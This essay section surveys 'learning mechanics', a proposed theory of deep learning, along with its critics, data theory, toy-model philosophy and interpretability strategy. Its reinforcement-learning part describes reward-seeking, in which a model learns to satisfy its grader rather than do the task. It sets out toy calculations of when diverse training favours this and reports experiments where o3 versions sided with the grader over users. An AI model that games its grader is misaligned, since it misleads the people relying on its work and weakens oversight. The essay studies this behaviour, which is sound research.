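Each toy model in the preceding sections explains one part of deep learning. The patch formula for diffusion models doesn't help anyone choose a learning rate, and the two-variable model of sharpness doesn't show which features a network has learned. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that such results are nevertheless the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. Critics doubt that the theory will be useful, or that it will cover enough to count as a theory of deep learning.

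### The case for learning mechanics

Mechanics explains how forces move objects. In training, gradients act like forces, moving a network through the space of possible weights. Simon and colleagues want a theory that describes totals and averages, such as the loss or the sharpness, without following every weight. It should predict what typically happens, precisely enough that an experiment could prove it wrong. The older theory of capacity was meant to give worst-case guarantees instead.

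They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging, each with a parallel in physics.

| Evidence | Examples in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable cases | Deep linear networks, kernel regression | Hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the problem | Infinite width or depth | Gas laws |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
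| Settings that theorists can separate | Learning rates that carry over between widths | Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be turbulent |
| Behaviour that many systems share | Similar representations in different networks | Different materials behaving alike near a phase transition |

One of the empirical laws describes what a network's first layer learns. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2024 that after training, approximately,

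W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights and ∇f lists how much the output changes with each input. The layer therefore gives the most weight to the inputs that affect the output most. Take the earlier example in which the answer is x₁x₂ and the other 998 inputs are irrelevant. The slope is x₂ for the first input, x₁ for the second and zero for the others. Averaging gives a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each relevant input and zeros everywhere else. This is the selection that a fixed kernel can't make. However, the law relates the trained weights to the trained function, so it doesn't explain how the network found the two inputs. Theorists have explained it only in part.

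Work on training settings has produced rules besides μP. Suppose a developer takes two small SGD steps at learning rate η, on equal-sized batches with gradients g₁ and g₂. If the weights barely move between the steps, the total change is −η(g₁ + g₂). One step on the combined batch at twice the learning rate gives the same change, −2η × ½(g₁ + g₂). A developer who doubles the batch size can therefore double the learning rate and take half as many steps. For Adam, Malladi and colleagues argued in 2022 that the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size.

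These rules don't say how large the batch should be. Larger batches need fewer steps but more computation in total. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple model of this trade-off in 2018:

(S/S_min − 1)(C/C_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps, C is the total computation, and S_min and C_min are their smallest possible values. Training with twice the minimum number of steps takes twice the minimum computation, while training with only 10% more than the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum computation.

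If very different networks behave alike, the reason should lie in what they have in common, and a toy model with those common parts might be enough to find it. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when they get the same data, computation and training recipe. Diffusion models with different architectures can turn the same noise into nearly identical images. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models.

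But Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Architecture can also matter a great deal, as Levine and Weiss found with their U-Nets. Nobody yet knows how wide a range of conditions networks converge under.

### What the theory demands and what it lacks

Simon and colleagues want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They call a theory fundamental if it starts from the description of training itself and eventually explains every assumption it makes. The original central flow does not meet this standard because one of its conditions comes from experiment. A useful theory, in their sense, would greatly reduce the tuning of settings, help people design datasets, and provide rigorous foundations for safety work.

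Humility means stating where the theory fails, and it is expected to fail in many small or handcrafted networks. Many toy models are networks of this kind, which complicates their use as evidence. A theory could be wrong about a toy model and still be right about large networks, and success on a toy model doesn't show that the theory will hold for larger ones.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general framework for networks that are both deep and nonlinear. Deep linear networks have realistic interactions between weights but can compute only linear functions, while kernel regression can compute nonlinear functions but lacks those interactions. A few solvable models avoid both limitations, but each covers only a special case.

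No method can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws across realistic settings. The measured exponents don't look like the simple fractions that a short argument about dimensions might give. They probably depend on details of the data, and perhaps on the architecture and optimizer too. Simon and colleagues also have no formal definition of a feature and no explanation of why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain stochastic gradient descent. These are among ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve within the next decade.

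Much of the program relies on the discretization hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones. If this is right, being finite saves money but generally makes a network worse. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if someone showed that finite size has a general benefit that people can't get any other way. It is good that they name a test, but the last condition makes it hard to carry out, because someone could always propose another way to get the same benefit.

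### Is the theory useful, and does it cover enough?

Lawrence Chan, who worked with Nanda on the modular addition network, wrote *Quick paper review*. Chan thinks the case for some kind of theory is stronger than the case that it will be useful or broad. Earlier sections discussed Chan's complaint that the field mostly explains results after the fact and gives engineers little apart from μP.

That complaint is accurate for most of the field, but there are other exceptions. Stylized models led Springer and colleagues to identify catastrophic overtraining, and Schaipp and colleagues used a theorem about convex functions to find a better learning-rate schedule, though both effects were small.

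Simon and colleagues reply that theories of individual parts can help practitioners long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Besides μP, they mention scaling laws, methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's outputs back to its training data, and optimizers that theory helped motivate, including Muon. Scaling laws have been very useful, but they are a weaker example because researchers found them by fitting curves to experiments, and theorists are still trying to explain them. Muon shows that a theoretical idea can lead to a good tool without fully explaining it, since its stability still doesn't fit the theory that covers Adam.

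Chan's objection about breadth is harder to answer. Learning mechanics doesn't aim to find the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit an individual model for dangerous behaviour. Chan concludes that it would fall short of being a theory of deep learning even if it achieved everything its supporters hope for.

Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. Meaning is hard to express in equations. For example, nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. So the disagreement over breadth is partly about whether the paper's title overstates the theory's scope.

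Another practical question is whether a first-principles theory would help interpretability research. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that features are directions in a network's activations, that a mechanism is confined to certain components, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler parts. With a theory of when training produces sparse features, researchers would know when to trust a sparse autoencoder. Such a theory would answer much of Chan's objection, but none exists yet.

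Another common objection is that decades of searching would have produced a theory of deep learning by now if one could be found. Simon and colleagues point out that large networks have worked well only recently, so theorists have many new observations to explain and can test ideas much faster. Other sciences also took decades to mature. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that the effort will succeed.

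### Do we need a theory of data instead?

A commenter on *Quick paper review* drew a different lesson from the same disappointing record. The commenter found the theory of deep learning impressive and argued that if such sophisticated theory still explains little about the largest language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data.

The argument uses the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a network has seen every entry but one in a table of zeros and ones, and every possible table is equally likely. Half of the tables that match the known entries have a zero in the missing place and half have a one, so no method can guess correctly more than half the time. Networks can generalise only because real data have structure. According to the reader, existing theory mostly covers coarse facts about signals. These are much like the fact that a firing neuron in the brain must trigger about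 one other on average, or activity would die out or explode. Such facts don't describe what the network computes. No theory can work out from the three loss functions that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, though this is obvious to anyone.

Chan replied that the failure of a sophisticated theory is no better evidence than the failure of a simple one. The random-label experiments of 2016 had already shown that an explanation of generalisation must refer to what the network is trained to learn. Chan also noted that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to the learner as much as to the data, because a rock learns nothing however well structured its data are. Chan then asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to be more useful than the theory it would replace, or assume that an adequate explanation exists.

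Simon and colleagues answer that learning mechanics needs both theories. The diffusion model experiments in the previous section support this view, because changing the data and changing the network each affected the results.

The theory of data has made most progress when researchers measured something in real data, as Karkada and colleagues did for word vectors and Cagnetta and colleagues did for scaling exponents. Brill's percolation model still lacks such a measurement. Simon and colleagues ask whether a small set of statistics of the data could determine what a network learns. If the set had to be very large, Chan's doubt about whether an adequate explanation exists would look much stronger.

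Simplifying the data can also change what a network learns. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2020), Felix Hill, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained simulated agents to follow instructions about objects, then tested them on new combinations of words. The agents generalised better when, during training, they saw objects from their own moving viewpoint, with richly varied images. A researcher who had studied only the simplest environment would have underestimated what the same kind of network could do.

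This is a serious problem for any toy model with a single, impoverished dataset. But a toy model can help explain why rich data matter if its designer varies the richness of the data. Raventós and colleagues, for example, varied the number of regression rules in the training data, which determined whether their transformers could handle new rules.

### How networks could work and how they do work

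In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), the philosophers Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann distinguish embedded toy models from autonomous ones. An embedded model simplifies a general theory that experiments have confirmed, as a model of a single planet circling the Sun simplifies Newtonian mechanics. An autonomous model has no such theory behind it. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods separate even though each person only wants to avoid being in a small minority. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded models can, under certain conditions, show how something actually happens, while autonomous ones often show only how it could happen.

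Toy models of deep learning are hard to classify. Researchers know the exact rule that changes every weight, whereas Schelling had no exact rule for how people move house. But researchers can't tell from this rule alone which details a model can leave out. With Newtonian mechanics, physicists can calculate the pull of other planets on the one they are modeling, and so estimate the error from ignoring it.

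Some toy models come close to being embedded because researchers derive them from the equations of a particular network. Examples include the central flow and the linearization of a network around its starting weights. In both cases, researchers can run the original network beside the approximation and measure how far the two diverge. The toy model of superposition and the percolation model are autonomous. Their designers chose the features or clusters, so the link to a language model is an analogy that needs separate evidence.

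In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) summarized an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, warning that the summary might contain mistakes. Cammarata helped popularize superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but now argues that they mostly don't. In an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. When Cammarata restricted layers to very few neurons, those neurons still seemed interpretable. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

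If this is right, the toy model correctly shows that networks could fill their neurons with unrelated features, but large networks mostly don't. Cammarata's claim would not overturn all the evidence for superposition, because the best evidence concerns the vectors that carry information between layers, which must represent far more tokens than they have entries. The claim is about the neurons inside a layer, which usually outnumber those entries several times over, so sharing neurons between features is less necessary. The audit also depends on someone's judgement of what counts as one job. As Africa notes, the essay presents its conclusion as a working hypothesis.

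Experiments on a trained network can show, without any general theory, that a possible explanation is the actual one, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's did for the helix that language models use to add numbers. But such experiments have to be repeated for each model and mechanism. A confirmed learning mechanics could show in advance which simplifications are safe, and toy models that are now autonomous would become embedded in it. This may be a better reason to want the theory than its practical uses so far.

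### Full explanation or working tools

Simon and colleagues describe a similar recent split among interpretability researchers between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which wants methods that work in particular cases.

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, has become a leading advocate of the pragmatic approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, trying simple methods first, and judging progress on a task with a measurable result. For example, the team had earlier compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes and found that the probes worked better, which they would not have learned by checking only whether the autoencoder's features looked meaningful.

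Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the same direction in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would focus less on explaining networks completely and more on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The change is significant because Anthropic's researchers introduced the toy model of superposition and did much of the work of scaling up sparse autoencoders.

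Some researchers still defend the ambitious view. Africa thinks that if Cammarata is right about neurons, understanding a whole network may be far easier than people assumed. PIRAMID, the group that continued Lin's work on the neural tangent kernel, also argues for theory and proposes to reach it both by making toy models steadily more realistic and by simplifying a real model. Both routes are useful for the kernel method, because researchers can check its answers in modular addition but must test it on a model such as Gemma to learn whether it finds anything in ordinary language.

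The choice between the camps depends partly on how much time there is. Simon and colleagues give their open problems about ten years, while Anthropic's team wants results in a year and a half. Anyone who expects dangerous AI systems soon has good reason to prefer tools that already work a little. But a tool tested on today's models may fail on later ones, and without a theory of why it works, nobody can predict when. A pragmatic team can reduce this risk by retesting its tools on every new model, but the tests need cases where the right answer is known, and toy models are one of the few sources of such cases.

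### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

All the models so far involve learning from examples with known answers. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This raises the safety question of whether a model learns to do the task or learns to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Researchers call the second behavior reward-seeking, and it looks the same as doing the task until the grader makes a mistake.

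*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking. It hypothesises that more diverse training does, and that enough diversity will make reasoning about reward dominate by the end of training even if the model rarely does it at the start. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the boundary between where this reasoning comes to dominate and where it does not is nearly a straight line.

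A simple calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a model uses a strategy with probability p, and earns a reward of 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. If one adjustable number z sets the probability, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then raising the average reward by gradient steps of rate 1 gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p)

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its own square, as the competing frequencies did in modular addition. A strategy that starts at p₀ starts to grow rapidly after a time of about 1/p₀.

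Now suppose the training is divided equally among E environments. A habit that helps in only one of them gets 1/E of the practice, so if it starts at q₀, it takes off after about E/q₀. Reward-seeking helps everywhere and gets practice all the time, so it takes off after about 1/p₀. It therefore comes first if

E > q₀/p₀

If the habit starts at 1 in 100 and reward-seeking at 1 in 10,000, reward-seeking wins when there are more than 100 environments. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, it needs more than 1,000 environments to win. Whichever strategy becomes common first earns nearly all the available reward, so there is little pressure for the other to grow.

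The calculation assumes that reward-seeking always carries over from one environment to another and that habits never do, but real habits carry over to some extent. A model that learns to check its work in one kind of programming task will probably do so in others, and diverse training would then also strengthen this good habit. Whether diverse training is dangerous therefore depends on which general strategies the model already has.

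Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* studies how a model's tendencies before RL affect the outcome. One of its main ideas is that RL favours strategies that are already common. In the equation above, a strategy that starts ten times as common begins to grow rapidly ten times as soon. This suggests that developers may be able to influence the outcome with the least effort before RL begins.

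Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, took a more general approach. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The researchers come from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but the broader research agenda is Apollo's alone.

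The framework was tested on several models and RL training setups, so it is not purely theoretical, and quantitative measurements could help settle arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. But it is easier to confirm that a framework accounts for changes in traits than to confirm that varied training will turn a particular large model into a reward-seeker. Whether it does also depends on which strategies the model starts with and how well each one transfers.

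Experiments on reward-seeking itself have given mixed results. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of RL. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Versions with more RL sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect.

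The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and their training differ in many ways. If diversity is what matters, Olmo's training may not have been diverse enough. But that explanation is too easy to give after seeing the results. A fair test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total computation, and predict beforehand which copies will side with the grader.

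Another theory predicts the order in which RL produces different kinds of behaviour. It builds on singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which Simon and colleagues regard as a different route to the same goal. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, the most probable region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of

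nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss and λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well, which makes the solution simple in this sense.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, and a complex one has L = 0.05 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 114 and the complex one 119, so the simple one is more probable because its score is lower. With 2,000 examples, the scores are 215 and 176, so the complex one is more probable. More data therefore cause sudden jumps from simple solutions to complex ones.

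*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves a similar result for RL, with regret in place of the loss. Regret is how far a model's reward falls short of the best possible. The result suggests training should move from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret. In a gridworld, a small artificial environment made of squares, regret fell in sudden steps while the learning coefficient rose, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases".

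The steps resemble those of deep linear networks, but the theory derives them differently. The proof concerns Bayesian probabilities, while the network learned by stochastic gradient descent. The link between the two is therefore a hypothesis, which the gridworld results support. The gridworld setting is also much simpler than that of a language model that writes computer programs.

### When AI can prove the theorems

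AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This makes more pressing the objection that people have little reason to build learning mechanics, since AI may understand itself before they do.

Simon and colleagues give three answers. First, theory is already useful, so near-term progress is worth having. Second, breakthroughs will probably come from scientists working with AI before they come from AI alone. Third, people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, unless they are willing to let the systems oversee one another. In *Quick paper review*, Chan finds these the weakest of their replies, mainly because Chan doubts that present theory is useful.

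Chan's objection doesn't undermine the argument about oversight, because that argument doesn't depend on present usefulness. The prediction that breakthroughs will need human scientists is less secure, given how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics.

Working with a toy model means choosing a simplification, solving it, and checking whether the solution describes real networks. AI should make the second step, which includes proofs, much less work. Several gaps noted in earlier sections belong to this step, such as the lack of an explanation for Hayou's finding that the best learning rate settles faster than the proven bound. AI could also help researchers find the solvable models of deep, nonlinear networks that Simon and colleagues want, by letting them try many candidates that would once have taken months each.

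Choosing a toy model is harder to hand over to AI, because there is often no proof to check. In an early case of AI helping with learning theory, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the appendix for Memana's counterexample on modular addition. The proof settles a mathematical question, but deciding how much the result matters for real networks required a separate judgement about which starting weights are typical.

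Testing can also remain difficult after the mathematics is finished. Mathematicians have proved the convex theorem that Schaipp and colleagues used, but nobody knows why it describes neural networks. Proving theorems faster doesn't directly explain this. AI agents can run many small experiments to look for an explanation, but experiments on the largest models will remain expensive, and the companies that own those models will still decide who can run the experiments.

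Making proofs easier to produce could even make it harder to find a good explanation. If AI can solve thousands of toy models, many of them will reproduce the same learning curve, so matching a known curve will be weaker evidence for a model than it is now. Researchers will need to find measurements for which the models predict different results. AI might also produce a theory that predicts networks' behavior accurately but is too complicated for people to follow. Such a theory could satisfy engineers, but it would not meet Simon and colleagues' demand that a theory be intuitive, and it would be of little help to people trying to oversee the systems it describes.
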